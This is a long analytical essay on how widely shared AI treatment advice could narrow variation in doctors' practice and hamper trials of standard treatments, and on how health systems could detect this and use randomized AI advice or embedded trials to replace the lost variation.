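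Staff can also undermine a trial after it starts. In the early 1950s, the American eye doctor Arnall Patz tested whether high levels of oxygen were blinding premature babies. Some nurses were so sure the babies needed oxygen that they turned it up at night for those assigned to receive less. A larger trial soon confirmed that high levels of oxygen were dangerous.

An AI adviser built into patients' records could unintentionally cause similar trouble. If the adviser recommends a drug for everyone with a condition, that will include trial participants assigned not to take it. Some doctors would follow the prompt, which would make the two groups' treatment more alike and any effect of the drug harder to detect. Hospitals could prevent this by switching off that recommendation for participants.

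### Lawsuits and legal standards

A doctor who leaves out a standard treatment also has to consider her liability if the patient dies. According to Sánchez, malpractice law defines negligence as a departure from the customary standard of care. Using AI is not yet customary, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. But custom already discourages a doctor from abandoning a standard treatment on her own, whether or not an AI recommends that treatment.

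The law gives some protection to doctors who hold minority views. Under *Bolam*, an English case from 1957, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, and later courts have required that opinion to have a logical basis. If shared AI advice left fewer doctors departing from standard practice, a dissenter might find it harder to show that responsible colleagues agreed with her, even if the legal rule stayed the same. An approved trial with the patient's consent would protect her better than a private decision to stop prescribing the treatment.

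Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI advice could add to the pressure. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and his colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he had accepted the advice than if he had rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, he gained no similar benefit from rejecting the advice and providing standard care. A doctor who doubts a standard treatment and withholds it against an AI's advice is therefore likely to be judged more harshly if the patient is harmed than one who follows the advice.

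In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and his colleagues, participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI had spotted the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. In both studies, participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury would. The radiologist in Bernstein's study was also clearly mistaken, unlike a doctor who questions a treatment with little evidence behind it.

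We can only predict what courts will do. In Physicians Practice's *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (2026), two lawyers suggest that courts may come to judge doctors by a standard that assumes AI assistance. They also doubt that a jury would accept "AI told me so" as a defence, and expect doctors to have to explain why they followed or overrode a recommendation. Written reasons for overriding AI could help researchers by showing which treatments doctors doubt. Sánchez cites an opinion article saying that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Those claims don't show how courts treat doctors who reject AI advice.

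### Insurers and quality measures

Payment rules can discourage dissent and recruitment to trials. In the 1990s, many American cancer specialists believed that very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant would save women with breast cancer. Insurers often refused to pay, calling the treatment experimental. Patients sued, and in 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against one insurer. As coverage spread, women could have the transplant without joining a trial that might assign them to ordinary chemotherapy, and the randomized trials took years to recruit enough patients. Most of those reported in 1999 found no benefit, and investigators later found that the most favourable one was fraudulent.

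Quality measures can make a practice hard to give up. Until 2007, the organization that rates American health plans scored them on how many heart attack patients received beta-blockers. It retired the measure because nearly every plan scored well. A hospital scored this way gets a lower score if it stops prescribing the drug, unless the measure excludes patients in trials. If a future measure counted how often doctors followed an AI's recommendations, it would discourage them from departing from its advice on many treatments at once.

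Insurers don't yet appear to put much pressure on doctors to use AI advice. Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) report in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* that doctors and hospitals get no payment for using most AI tools. Insurers do use AI when deciding whether to authorize a treatment in advance, and many American physicians believe that this harms patients, but no study had examined its effect on how often insurers refuse. Such decisions would matter most to a doctor who wanted to replace a standard treatment with another, since she needs no insurer's permission to leave a treatment out.

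### How many sceptics does a trial need?

A few people can be enough to start a trial. Most past trials that overturned a standard treatment had no industry funding, and some tested treatments that doctors were prescribing widely. Grant reviewers who relied on AI might wrongly conclude that a question was settled, but a funder can decide to test a treatment because it is common and costly.

Recruitment needs more people, though they don't have to be sceptics. A doctor who favours the treatment can still enrol patients if she accepts that the question is open. The time needed to recruit is roughly

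T = N / (P × w × c)

Here N is the number of patients the trial needs, P is the number who develop the condition each year, w is the share whose doctors are willing to enrol them, and c is the share of those patients who agree. Nearly half of eligible patients joined REDUCE-AMI, so the table uses c = 0.5. The other figures are hypothetical.

| Condition | New patients a year | Patients needed | Years if 10% of doctors are willing | Years if 2% are willing | Years if 0.5% are willing |
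|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Rare | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 20 | 80 |

A trial for a common condition could still go ahead after a large fall in the number of doctors willing to take part, but the same fall could make a trial for a rare condition impossible without other countries' help. If doctors abroad consulted the same AI, they might be just as reluctant.

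AI can also speed up recruitment by finding eligible patients whom busy staff would miss. In a randomized comparison published by Ozan Unlu and his colleagues in 2025, a language model searched patients' records for people who could join a heart failure trial. Staff using the model enrolled 35 patients, compared with 19 from a group of similar size whose records they searched by hand. The trial already had money and willing doctors, so the result is not evidence that AI can overcome reluctance.

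### Using AI to find doubtful practices

An AI might also begin the process by searching for standard treatments with little evidence behind them. Adam Elshaug and his colleagues in Australia did this by hand in 2012, listing more than 150 practices that might be ineffective or unsafe. A language model could read far more guidelines and trace each recommendation back to its evidence. Companies such as OpenEvidence could also tell funders which treatments doctors most often ask about, since repeated questions may be a sign of doubt.

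No published study appears to have tested whether an AI can pick out the standard treatments that trials will overturn, but even a mediocre system could be useful. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 untested treatments are useless, and that the AI flags 70% of the useless ones and 20% of the others. It would flag 300 treatments, of which 140 would be useless. A funder that tested 100 of the flagged treatments would expect to find about 47 useless ones, compared with 20 if it chose 100 at random from the whole list.

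Researchers could estimate the real figures from past trials by giving a model only what was known before each trial and asking it to rank a mix of practices that trials later overturned or confirmed. The models that Polzak and colleagues tested often mistook uncertain effects for "no difference", so a finder built on them might miss some of the practices most in need of a trial. It could also miss treatments so familiar that hardly anyone writes about them, and those with plenty of misleading evidence, such as hormone therapy in 1998.

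A list of doubtful treatments won't lead to trials unless somebody pays for the trials. A public funder could set aside money each year to test the treatments ranked highest on the list, after clinicians and patients had removed those with an obvious benefit. It could then start a trial even if no doctor had objected to the treatment, though it would still have to persuade enough doctors to enrol their patients.

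## How could a loss of informative variation be detected?

Funders choosing which doubtful treatments to test would benefit from knowing where doctors are starting to agree, because those treatments will soon be harder to study. A health system could measure this growing agreement, but a single figure for all its decisions would be hard to interpret. Ostrovsky and colleagues describe the hope that AI will fix unwarranted variation, so a hospital might announce a fall in variation as a success when a researcher would count it as a loss.

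Some researchers already treat agreement as the goal. In *Effect of AI-driven simulation integrated with virtual case-based training*, 50 junior eye doctors spent 12 weeks on training that included AI, and another 50 trained conventionally. Their agreement with an expert consensus reached a median kappa of 0.93 with AI and 0.52 without it. Higher agreement is an improvement if the experts were right about how to treat the patients, but kappa doesn't measure whether they were.

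### Choosing decisions in advance

A health system could separate gains from losses by sorting treatment decisions according to how certain the evidence is before it measures anything. Nobody appears to have tried this.

| Evidence on the treatment | What it would probably mean if doctors' decisions became more alike |
|---|---|
| High certainty that it helps | A gain, if more patients get it |
| High certainty that it doesn't help | A gain, if fewer patients get it |
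| Low or very low certainty | A warning sign, whichever option doctors settle on |
| Plentiful evidence that experts interpret differently | A warning sign, unless new research has settled the dispute |

An average over all decisions could hide a loss of variation. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that AI advice has little effect on straightforward sepsis cases, because guidelines already settle the treatment. Cancer care may be similar. According to the review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, AI systems typically agree with teams of specialists more than 70% of the time where guidelines are clear, and less often about frail patients or rare tumours. If most of a hospital's decisions are routine, its average could stay the same while doctors converge on the contested ones.

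The procedure could have six steps:

1. Choose perhaps 60 decisions, and have clinicians, patients and methodologists rate the evidence on each.
2. Measure how much doctors differed on each decision during several years before the AI tool arrived.
3. Record which doctors have access to the tool, from what date, and what it recommends.
4. Repeat the measurements every year with the same statistical model.
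5. Compare the trend for weakly supported decisions with the trend for well-supported ones, and with the trend among doctors whose access is different.
6. If a warning survives checking, tell researchers and funders while some doctors still do things differently.

Analysts who chose which decisions to study after the fact could pick the ones where variation had fallen by chance. Older records can help them find good candidates in advance. *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance* (Lim, Ji and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds the kinds of patients on whom doctors disagree. It predicts each patient's treatment from their characteristics alone, then divides doctors into those who give the treatment more often than predicted and those who don't. Next it finds the patients on whom the two groups differ most, regroups the doctors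 using only those patients, and repeats both steps until the result stops changing.

Lim and colleagues applied the method to the first drug that 3,576 Americans received for type 2 diabetes. Metformin is the usual first choice. Doctors in 176 group practices differed most over patients with reduced kidney function, a traditional reason to avoid metformin, and patients with no obvious reason to avoid it. The algorithm does not determine whether variation is good or bad, so somebody would still have to rate the evidence.

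### What to measure

No single measure covers everything that researchers could lose.

| Measure | What it would detect | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between clinicians, adjusted for their patients | Doctors' habits becoming more alike | Treatments, patients' characteristics and a code for each clinician |
| Share of patients with a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 | Fewer kinds of patients receiving both options | Treatments and detailed patient characteristics |
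| Effective sample size | Less precise comparisons of treated and untreated patients | The same |
| Gap in treatment rates between doctors with different habits | Weaker instruments | Dated treatments and a code for each clinician |
| Override rates and reasons | Doctors questioning the advice less, or only for certain patients | The advice displayed, the treatment given and the doctor's reasons |
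| New trials of established practices | Fewer doubts leading to tests | Trial registries, and reviewers to judge which practices are established |

A loss of variation is simplest to detect in dosing, where analysts can compare the spread of doctors' choices. *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation* compared starting doses of a fertility hormone and found less spread with AI-assisted care. This is rare evidence of narrowing in routine care, though it concerns a tool for setting one dose rather than a general adviser. The AI-assisted approach also limited doses to fixed steps, which could account for some of the narrowing. The study did not establish whether more consistent doses led to better outcomes.

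The share of patients with a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 is easy to understand but can change abruptly. If doctors are evenly split over every patient and an AI recommends the treatment for all of them, the share stays at 100% until the AI determines 80% of decisions, then drops to zero. Analysts also need to use the same propensity model from year to year, because a model that predicts doctors' choices better will show less overlap even if the doctors haven't changed.

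Oberst and colleagues describe overlap using rules that could identify patients who no longer fall within it, such as those over 75. They warn that a model can assign a middling propensity to a kind of patient who rarely appears in the data, so analysts should also count the patients of each kind.

Effective sample size gives an earlier warning. If each patient has a weight w, it is

(Σw)² / Σw²

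If 90 of 100 untreated patients have a propensity of 0.5 and the other 10 have a propensity of 0.98, the usual weighting counts each patient in the first group twice and each in the second 50 times. The formula gives 680² / 25,360, or about 18, so the 100 patients provide only about as much information as 18 equally weighted patients.

If the gap in treatment rates between doctors with different habits falls by 30%, researchers need roughly twice as many patients, so a fall of that size would be a reasonable threshold for a warning.

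Doctors may rarely override an AI because they agreed with it before seeing its advice, because the advice persuaded them for good reasons, or because they stopped checking it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that people don't always review AI output effectively. Doctors' reasons for their decisions help to distinguish these cases. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* describes clinicians who disregard the AI altogether, who adjust their plan when they find its recommendation useful, and who consider the recommendation but keep their own plan. Hospitals could record which of these responses doctors gave, both for overrides and for a sample of accepted recommendations.

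The number of new trials responds too slowly to serve as a warning. If 20 trials of established practices normally start each year and the true rate falls to 14, researchers would need more than seven years of data from before the fall and more than seven from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The count would be more useful later, to check whether fewer trials followed a loss of variation.

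Patients' outcomes are also a poor early warning. In its report on a 2026 trial of AI decision support in primary care, the medical reference service epocrates notes that detecting modest improvements in outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. Changes in doctors' decisions should be detectable with far fewer patients.

Asking doctors whether variation has fallen would be easier than measuring it, but they may be wrong. *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer* describes a simulation of cancer team meetings in which users of an AI tool expected it to make decisions less variable. The researchers found no significant shift in how the teams distributed patients across risk groups. This doesn't prove that variability stayed the same, because teams could agree more about individual patients without changing the overall distribution.

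### The median odds ratio

The median odds ratio is a convenient measure of variation between clinicians in yes-or-no decisions. For two randomly chosen clinicians seeing patients with the same recorded characteristics, the odds ratio is the higher odds of treatment divided by the lower. The median odds ratio is the middle value over all such pairs, and it equals 1 if clinicians don't differ. *Using multi-level regression to determine associations and estimate causes and effects* explains the measure for anaesthesia.

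If p is a clinician's chance of giving the treatment, the log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)]. A statistical model estimates τ², the variance between clinicians on this scale, after adjusting for their patients. Assuming that clinicians' log-odds follow a normal distribution,

median odds ratio = exp(0.6745 × √(2τ²))

The difference in log-odds between two clinicians has variance 2τ², and half of all differences are smaller in size than 0.6745 standard deviations. At τ² = 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 1, so the median odds ratio is exp(0.6745), or 1.96. If τ² falls to 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.447 and the median odds ratio is exp(0.302), or 1.35.

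When about half of patients get the treatment, a typical pair of clinicians would go from treating 58% and 42% of similar patients to treating 54% and 46%. Researchers using clinicians' treatment habits as an instrumental variable would then need about five times as many patients.

The median odds ratio can miss the loss of variation that matters most for lock-in. For a treatment that about 90% of patients receive, two doctors with an odds ratio of 1.96 might treat 92.7% and 86.5% of similar patients. If an AI recommends the treatment for everyone and determines 90% of each doctor's decisions, they will treat 99.3% and 98.7%. The gap between them falls from 6.1 percentage points to 0.6, but the odds ratio only falls to 1.84, because the reluctant doctor still leaves nearly twice as many patients untreated as the keen one, even though both now leave very few. Analysts should therefore always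 report the gap in percentage points as well.

Analysts could also miss disagreement that doesn't come from doctors' habits. Two doctors might each treat half of their patients but choose different kinds of patients. If an AI persuaded them to choose the same kinds, the ratio would be 1 both before and after. Such disagreement may be common. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that only about 2% of the variation in physicians' judgements of AI health advice came from consistent differences between physicians, while about 82% was specific to the case. This is a reason to also track whether doctors choose the same kinds of patients, although judging an answer is not the same as treating a patient. A health system could also measure disagreement directly by asking a panel of doctors to answer the same written cases every year.

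Doctors work within hospitals and districts, and variation can change differently at each level. *Chronic polytherapy after myocardial infarction* examined whether patients kept taking their drugs after a heart attack and estimated a separate median odds ratio for each type of healthcare provider. If a hospital gives every doctor the same AI advice tool, differences among its doctors might shrink while differences between it and a hospital using another vendor's tool grow.

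### Separating AI from other causes

A new guideline, a cheaper drug or a merger can also make doctors' decisions more alike. A comparison group helps if the same event affects it too. The table gives invented figures for the gap, in percentage points, between doctors who favour a drug and doctors who don't.

| | Two years before the tool | Just before the tool | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
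| Hospitals that introduced the tool | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| Hospitals still waiting for it | 22 | 20 | 17 |

Before the tool arrived, the gap was falling by the same amount in both groups of hospitals, which makes the comparison more believable. Afterward, it fell by 8 points in the hospitals that had the tool and by 3 points in the others, so the tool's estimated effect is a fall of 5 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 8 points to the tool. If the gap had been falling faster beforehand in the hospitals that got the tool, analysts would need to allow for that trend.

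A price cut that reached both groups of hospitals would mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. So would a new guideline, unless doctors learned of it sooner through the AI. The AI would then have caused the extra narrowing, which would be welcome if the guideline rested on good evidence. A merger is harder to account for because it affects only some hospitals and may give their doctors shared protocols. Analysts could leave merged hospitals out, or check whether variation also fell in decisions the AI doesn't advise on.

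The layout of the record system can also change decisions. Medical Economics' *‘Choice overload’ may not apply to physicians, new study suggests* (2025) describes a study of 402 American primary care physicians. Prompts with two or more evidence-based alternatives made the physicians more likely to choose higher-quality care. If a hospital redesigned its prescribing screens when it connected an AI, analysts might mistake the effect of the screens for that of the advice.

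Researchers could look for a loss of variation by comparing clinicians who use AI with others at the same hospitals. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI to write notes with 6,770 others at the same institutions. That study was about paperwork, but a similar one could measure how much treatment decisions vary within each group. The comparison would be less reliable where doctors chose whether to use the tool.

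The effect may also change as doctors get used to the advice. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility. A doctor might check every recommendation in her first month and hardly any a year later, or might start ignoring them, so a health system shouldn't stop measuring after the first few months. Analysts should also keep measuring if doctors lose access, as European doctors did when OpenEvidence withdrew.

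Wang and Baiocchi also describe silent deployment, in which the software generates a recommendation but doesn't display it. With these recommendations from the waiting hospitals, analysts could look separately at decisions where the advice would have agreed with usual practice and those where it would not.

### False alarms and small numbers

A health system that tested 60 decisions each year for a fall in variation, at the usual 5% significance level, would expect about three false alarms a year if nothing had changed. Testing several measures for each decision would produce more. The system could reduce the number by choosing one main measure in advance and acting only on a fall that lasts two years, but waiting for the second year would delay its response by a year.

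A real drop in variation can also be harmless. In the HealthBench study, missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Doctors may therefore agree more if an AI prompts them to find out something they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers should also rate the evidence again before treating a drop in variation as a warning, in case a new trial has answered the question.

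Doctors can appear to become more alike just because a database records more patients per doctor each year. Even if every doctor has a 50% chance of treating each patient, their treatment rates will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points if they have 10 patients each and about 8 points if they have 40. The model behind the median odds ratio avoids this mistake by separating real differences from chance ones, but it needs a lot of data. Adam, Twabi and Manda (2021), in *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures*, found that the ratio was less accurate with 50 or fewer groups, however many people each group contained. They recommend at least 300 groups of at least 50 people, which would mean at least 15,000 patients to study one decision.

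Few doctors make the same difficult decision 50 times a year. Analysts could pool several years of data or compare hospitals instead of doctors, but comparing hospitals would miss convergence within each hospital. The diabetes data averaged fewer than nine patients per practice before Lim and colleagues excluded the smallest practices. Their method can work with such sparse data because it doesn't need a separate model for each practice.

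To guard against false discoveries, the researchers test the result on records they kept back from the algorithm. In the diabetes data, practices differed more over the kinds of patients the algorithm had picked out than over randomly chosen groups of the same size. The researchers still recommend confirming any result in independent data.

### Unrecorded use of AI

Many doctors consult AI on their own accounts, so a hospital without an official tool may still have many users. Suppose using an AI reduces the gap between doctors by 40%, and 90% of doctors use one in hospitals with an official tool, compared with 50% in other hospitals. The gap would shrink by about 36% in hospitals with the tool and 20% in those without it, so analysts would see a difference of only 16 percentage points. If AI use were equally common in both groups, they would see no difference, even though variation had fallen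 in both.

Companies could publish the monthly number of questions about each of the 60 decisions, by region and specialty, without revealing what any doctor asked. Analysts could then check whether variation fell fastest where doctors asked the most questions. Anonymous surveys would help estimate the use of general-purpose chatbots, whose owners may not know which users are doctors. Without such information, a comparison that shows no effect would be weak evidence that AI is harmless.

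### Who has the data, and who would do the monitoring?

Hospitals, insurers and national registries have records of treatments, and AI companies have the questions doctors asked and the answers they got. Public registries list new trials. There is little record of what doctors would have done without the AI's advice.

To evaluate health AI, Angus and colleagues suggest building a national system like Sentinel, an FDA-supported drug-monitoring programme, but with more detail about how people use each tool. They mainly want to know whether AI improves patients' health, but the same records could be used to measure variation. They think the best system may be a federated one, in which each hospital keeps its own data. To measure variation, each hospital could calculate its own figures and share only the totals. The Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, has announced plans to expand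 in this direction. Angus and colleagues expect it will be hard to keep the data up to date and to obtain information that companies regard as proprietary.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for this monitoring. American law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from the FDA's rules on medical devices, and many hospitals lack the money or expertise to evaluate their own tools. Angus and colleagues quote Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, who did not believe that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinical care. Even a capable hospital has little reason to pay for the monitoring, since the benefit of finding a mistaken treatment would go to patients everywhere. A public research funder or a national health service would have a stronger reason, and could make reporting usage figures a condition of buying a tool.

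Angus and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the proposed standards for monitoring health AI covered safety and whether hospitals followed the right procedures, but not whether patients' outcomes improved. No regulator, health service or company appears to have published measures of lost informative variation since then, though some may track parts of it privately. Atlases such as Dartmouth's already report how treatment differs between regions, so their publishers could start by adding how many doctors in each region use AI advice.

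## Can planned randomization replace the lost variation?

A health system that finds its doctors converging on a poorly tested treatment could randomly assign some patients to one of two accepted treatments. This would give a fairer comparison than trying to preserve the doctors' old differences in practice, and would usually need fewer patients. Those differences were never very good evidence, because the doctors who favour a treatment may also be more skilful or see healthier patients.

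Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025), in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, give an example of what can go wrong without randomization. Stents are small tubes that hold arteries open, and some release a drug. An analysis of Sweden's heart registry, adjusted for differences between patients, linked drug-releasing stents to more deaths after a year. Their share of stent use fell from about 60% in 2005 to 15% in 2007. Long-term results from randomized trials did not confirm the added risk.

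An AI adviser could produce stronger evidence by choosing at random between two accepted treatments and recording the probability it used. Researchers would then know the propensity instead of having to estimate it from incomplete records. If the AI randomly recommended each treatment to half of the patients, the two groups would contain about the same share of frail people, even if nobody had recorded who was frail. The probabilities could also differ between kinds of patients, as long as researchers knew them and used them to weight the results. Zhao recommends reporting such probabilities as part of the AI policy.

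### Treatment, advice or access

Researchers could randomize any of three things, and each answers a different question.

| What chance decides | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's treatment | Which treatment is better for patients who join the trial? | Doctors and patients have to accept the assignment |
| The AI's advice | What happens if the AI recommends one treatment instead of the other? | Doctors ignore some of the advice, which dilutes any difference |
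| Access to the AI | Do patients do better if their doctors have the tool? | The tool affects many treatments at once |

Randomized advice can also serve as an instrument for estimating the effect of the treatment itself. Researchers would compare patients according to what the AI advised, regardless of what their doctors did. In the earlier example, half of the patients were frail, and doctors overrode the AI mostly for frail patients. If the AI had randomly recommended a treatment that had no effect for 5,000 of the 10,000 patients and advised against it for the rest, each group would have had about 2,500 frail patients and 625 deaths, however often doctors overrode the advice.

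Like any instrument, the advice must affect patients only through the treatment. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that their bail experiment would not meet this condition if the judge told defendants the algorithm's recommendation and this changed the defendants' behaviour. In a medical trial, researchers could reduce the problem by giving every patient the same explanation of how their treatment was chosen.

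Showing or hiding advice is usually a weak way to study a treatment because it changes few treatment decisions. In the bail experiment, the judge agreed with the algorithm in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it. If showing medical advice changed treatment in only 5.6% of cases, researchers would need about 320 times as many patients as in a trial where everyone took the assigned treatment.

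*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening* (2025) notes that the right unit to randomize depends on how people use the system. Advice about individual patients can vary from one patient to the next. For access, it often makes more sense to randomize doctors or hospitals, because a doctor can't forget what the tool taught her when she sees the next patient. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so this takes a larger sample. With m patients per doctor and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the number of patients needed grows by a factor of

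1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many patients.

### How many patients would it take?

Suppose that 100,000 patients a year are eligible for either of two accepted treatments, and 10% of them die. A health system randomizes 10,000 of these patients, 5,000 to each treatment, and doctors treat the other 90,000 as usual. With n patients in each group and a death rate of p, the smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

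2.8 × √[2p(1 − p) / n]

With p = 0.1 and n = 5,000, this is 1.7 percentage points.

Now suppose the health system randomizes the AI's advice, and the advice determines the treatment of only 60% of patients. The other 40% would get the same treatment whatever the AI said. A true difference of 1.7 points between the treatments then produces a difference of only 1 point between the groups. To detect it, the health system needs to randomize 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many patients, about 28,000 instead of 10,000.

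| Patients randomized | Smallest detectable effect if everyone gets the assigned treatment (points) | Smallest detectable effect if advice changes treatment for 60% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 28,000 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Diluted advice would still be much more informative than doctors' habits. In the earlier example, doctors' prescribing rates for a drug differed by 30 percentage points, so comparing those doctors would require four times as many patients as a comparison based on the diluted advice. If the AI determined 45% of decisions and narrowed the gap between doctors to 16.5 points, comparing them would require about 13 times as many.

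Randomization should happen after the doctor asks the AI about a particular patient. If the health system instead randomized every eligible patient, those whose doctors never consulted the AI would dilute the difference further.

### Trials inside routine care

No published trial appears to have had a general AI adviser choose at random between two accepted treatments. But researchers have built large trials into ordinary care, and these show that randomization can add little work.

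RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, began in March 2020. According to *Benefit assessment of digital health applications*, the investigators planned it in two days, enrolled the first patient after nine days and reached 10,000 patients within two months. It is a platform trial, which means investigators can add treatments and drop ineffective ones without starting a new trial. Buccheri and colleagues describe how little work it required of hospital staff, who completed a one-page form when a patient joined and another when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days. Much of the remaining data came from national health records.

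By April 2023 the trial had randomized more than 48,000 people and produced 13 results that changed practice. It was the first to show that a drug, the steroid dexamethasone, reduced deaths from COVID-19. Within 28 days, 22.9% of patients on dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7% of those on usual care. The trial found no benefit from several other treatments, including some that had looked promising in large non-randomized studies.

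REMAP-CAP tested treatments for critically ill patients with pneumonia, including COVID-19, and could randomize the same patient to several kinds of treatment at once. REMAP-CAP also used response-adaptive randomization, in which patients become more likely to get a treatment as its results improve (Sirkis, Jones and Bowden, 2022, *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?*). RECOVERY kept its randomization probabilities fixed. In 2021 the REMAP-CAP investigators reported that 28% of patients given the drug tocilizumab died in hospital, compared with 36% of those who got neither it nor a similar drug. RECOVERY found a smaller benefit in a broader group of patients, with death rates of 31% and 35%.

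Those trials took place in an emergency, when doctors knew they had no established treatment. The Diuretic Comparison Project, a trial among American veterans, is closer to the situation that shared AI advice might create. It compared two old drugs for high blood pressure, hydrochlorothiazide and chlorthalidone. According to *Comparison of Cardiovascular and Safety Outcomes of Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide*, American guidelines in 2017 preferred chlorthalidone, although doctors mostly prescribed hydrochlorothiazide and no large trial had compared the two. An AI that followed the guidelines would have steered doctors towards chlorthalidone.

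*Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide and Kidney Outcomes in Patients With Hypertension* (Ishani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) describes how the trial worked. The investigators asked primary care doctors for consent through the electronic record system, then searched the records of consenting doctors' patients for people aged 65 or over who were already taking hydrochlorothiazide. Patients received information by post and gave consent by telephone. The investigators randomly assigned 13,523 of them to stay on hydrochlorothiazide or switch to chlorthalidone. Patients got the drugs from their usual pharmacies, stayed under the care of their own doctors, and made no extra visits.

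The Hospitalist (2022) reports almost identical results in the two groups after a median of 2.4 years. A heart attack, stroke or another main outcome occurred in 10.4% of patients on chlorthalidone and 10.0% of those on hydrochlorothiazide. Ishani and colleagues later found no significant difference in kidney disease either. But the American Academy of Family Physicians reports that low potassium was more common with chlorthalidone (6.0%) than with hydrochlorothiazide (4.4%).

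Observational studies of the same drugs had produced mixed results. In *Comparison of Clinical Outcomes and Safety Associated With Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide*, Edwards, Hundemer and colleagues (2021) followed 12,722 older adults and linked chlorthalidone to more kidney decline, more cardiovascular events and more low potassium. A much larger study of 730,255 people found no difference in effectiveness but worse safety with chlorthalidone. The trial also found no difference in effectiveness, and it found more low potassium with chlorthalidone, as both studies had. The smaller study's other findings may have come from confounding, or from differences in dose and patients.

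The veterans' trial also had weaknesses that a trial run through an AI adviser might share. The American College of Cardiology's *Diuretic Comparison Project* (2022) points out that patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, that the doses were lower than those usually linked to cardiovascular benefit, and that the outcomes came from administrative data. Some patients also changed drugs: 15.4% of those assigned to chlorthalidone went back to their old drug at some point, and 3.8% of the others switched to chlorthalidone. If all of them had switched at the start, the trial would have needed about 1.5 times as many patients for the same power.

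Software can also randomize patients at the moment of decision. In the TASTE trial, described by Buccheri and colleagues, Sweden's heart registry checked whether patients having a heart attack were eligible and randomized them within seconds. The trial tested whether doctors should routinely suck out the clot before reopening the artery. It enrolled 7,244 patients in less than three years and found no effect on deaths. Swedish doctors greatly reduced their use of the procedure before European guidelines advised against it.

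### When the AI or its users change

A company may replace an AI model before its trial ends. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) work out what researchers can still learn about the new model from the old trial. Suppose the trial tested software that alerted doctors to patients with risk scores above 60, and the company then lowers the threshold to 50. Nobody with a score between 50 and 60 triggered an alert during the trial, so researchers don't know how alerts would affect those patients. If those patients make up 10% of the total and researchers make no further assumptions, the range of possible overall death rates under the new threshold is at least 10 percentage points wide.

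Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models in the same trial, so that more kinds of patients receive different outputs. They reject using random alerts to fill the gaps, because frequent false alarms would make doctors trust the system less. An AI that presented a random choice as its medical opinion could lose doctors' trust in the same way. Unlike a trial of the AI itself, a randomized comparison of two drugs would still apply after the model is replaced, because a new model doesn't change what the drugs do.

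Doctors' behaviour may also change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of seeing advice for the first time from the extra effect of seeing it repeatedly. Adding the two gives the effect of using the tool for every patient. In a simplified version of one of their models, advice at first makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to choose what the AI recommends, and constant use adds another 20 points. If doctors in a trial saw the advice for only a random half of patients, they would get half the exposure, and the estimated effect would be about 30 points instead of 40.

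One proposed design would randomly assign doctors to have the AI tool throughout, never have it, start using it at different times, or lose it at different times. Researchers could then test whether doctors' decisions remain alike after the tool is gone. This design needs more doctors than a simple trial because some contribute little to the main comparison.

This problem is less serious when researchers randomize the advice in order to study a drug. If doctors gradually follow the advice more often, the gap in treatment rates between the two groups widens, and dividing the difference in outcomes by that gap accounts for the change. The advice for each new patient is still unrelated to her prognosis.

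An AI that shifted its advice towards the treatment that seemed to be working better would create a different problem, because changes in death rates over time could bias the comparison. Suppose that two drugs are equally good. In the first month, 500 patients get each drug and 12% die. In the second month, the AI gives 900 patients drug A and 100 drug B, and 8% die on each. Over both months, 9.4% of patients on A have died and 11.3% of those on B, only because a larger share of the A patients were treated in the second month, when the death rate was lower. Comparing patients within each month removes this error. RECOVERY likewise compares patients on each treatment with others who joined over the same period, according to *Study‐design in pandemics*.

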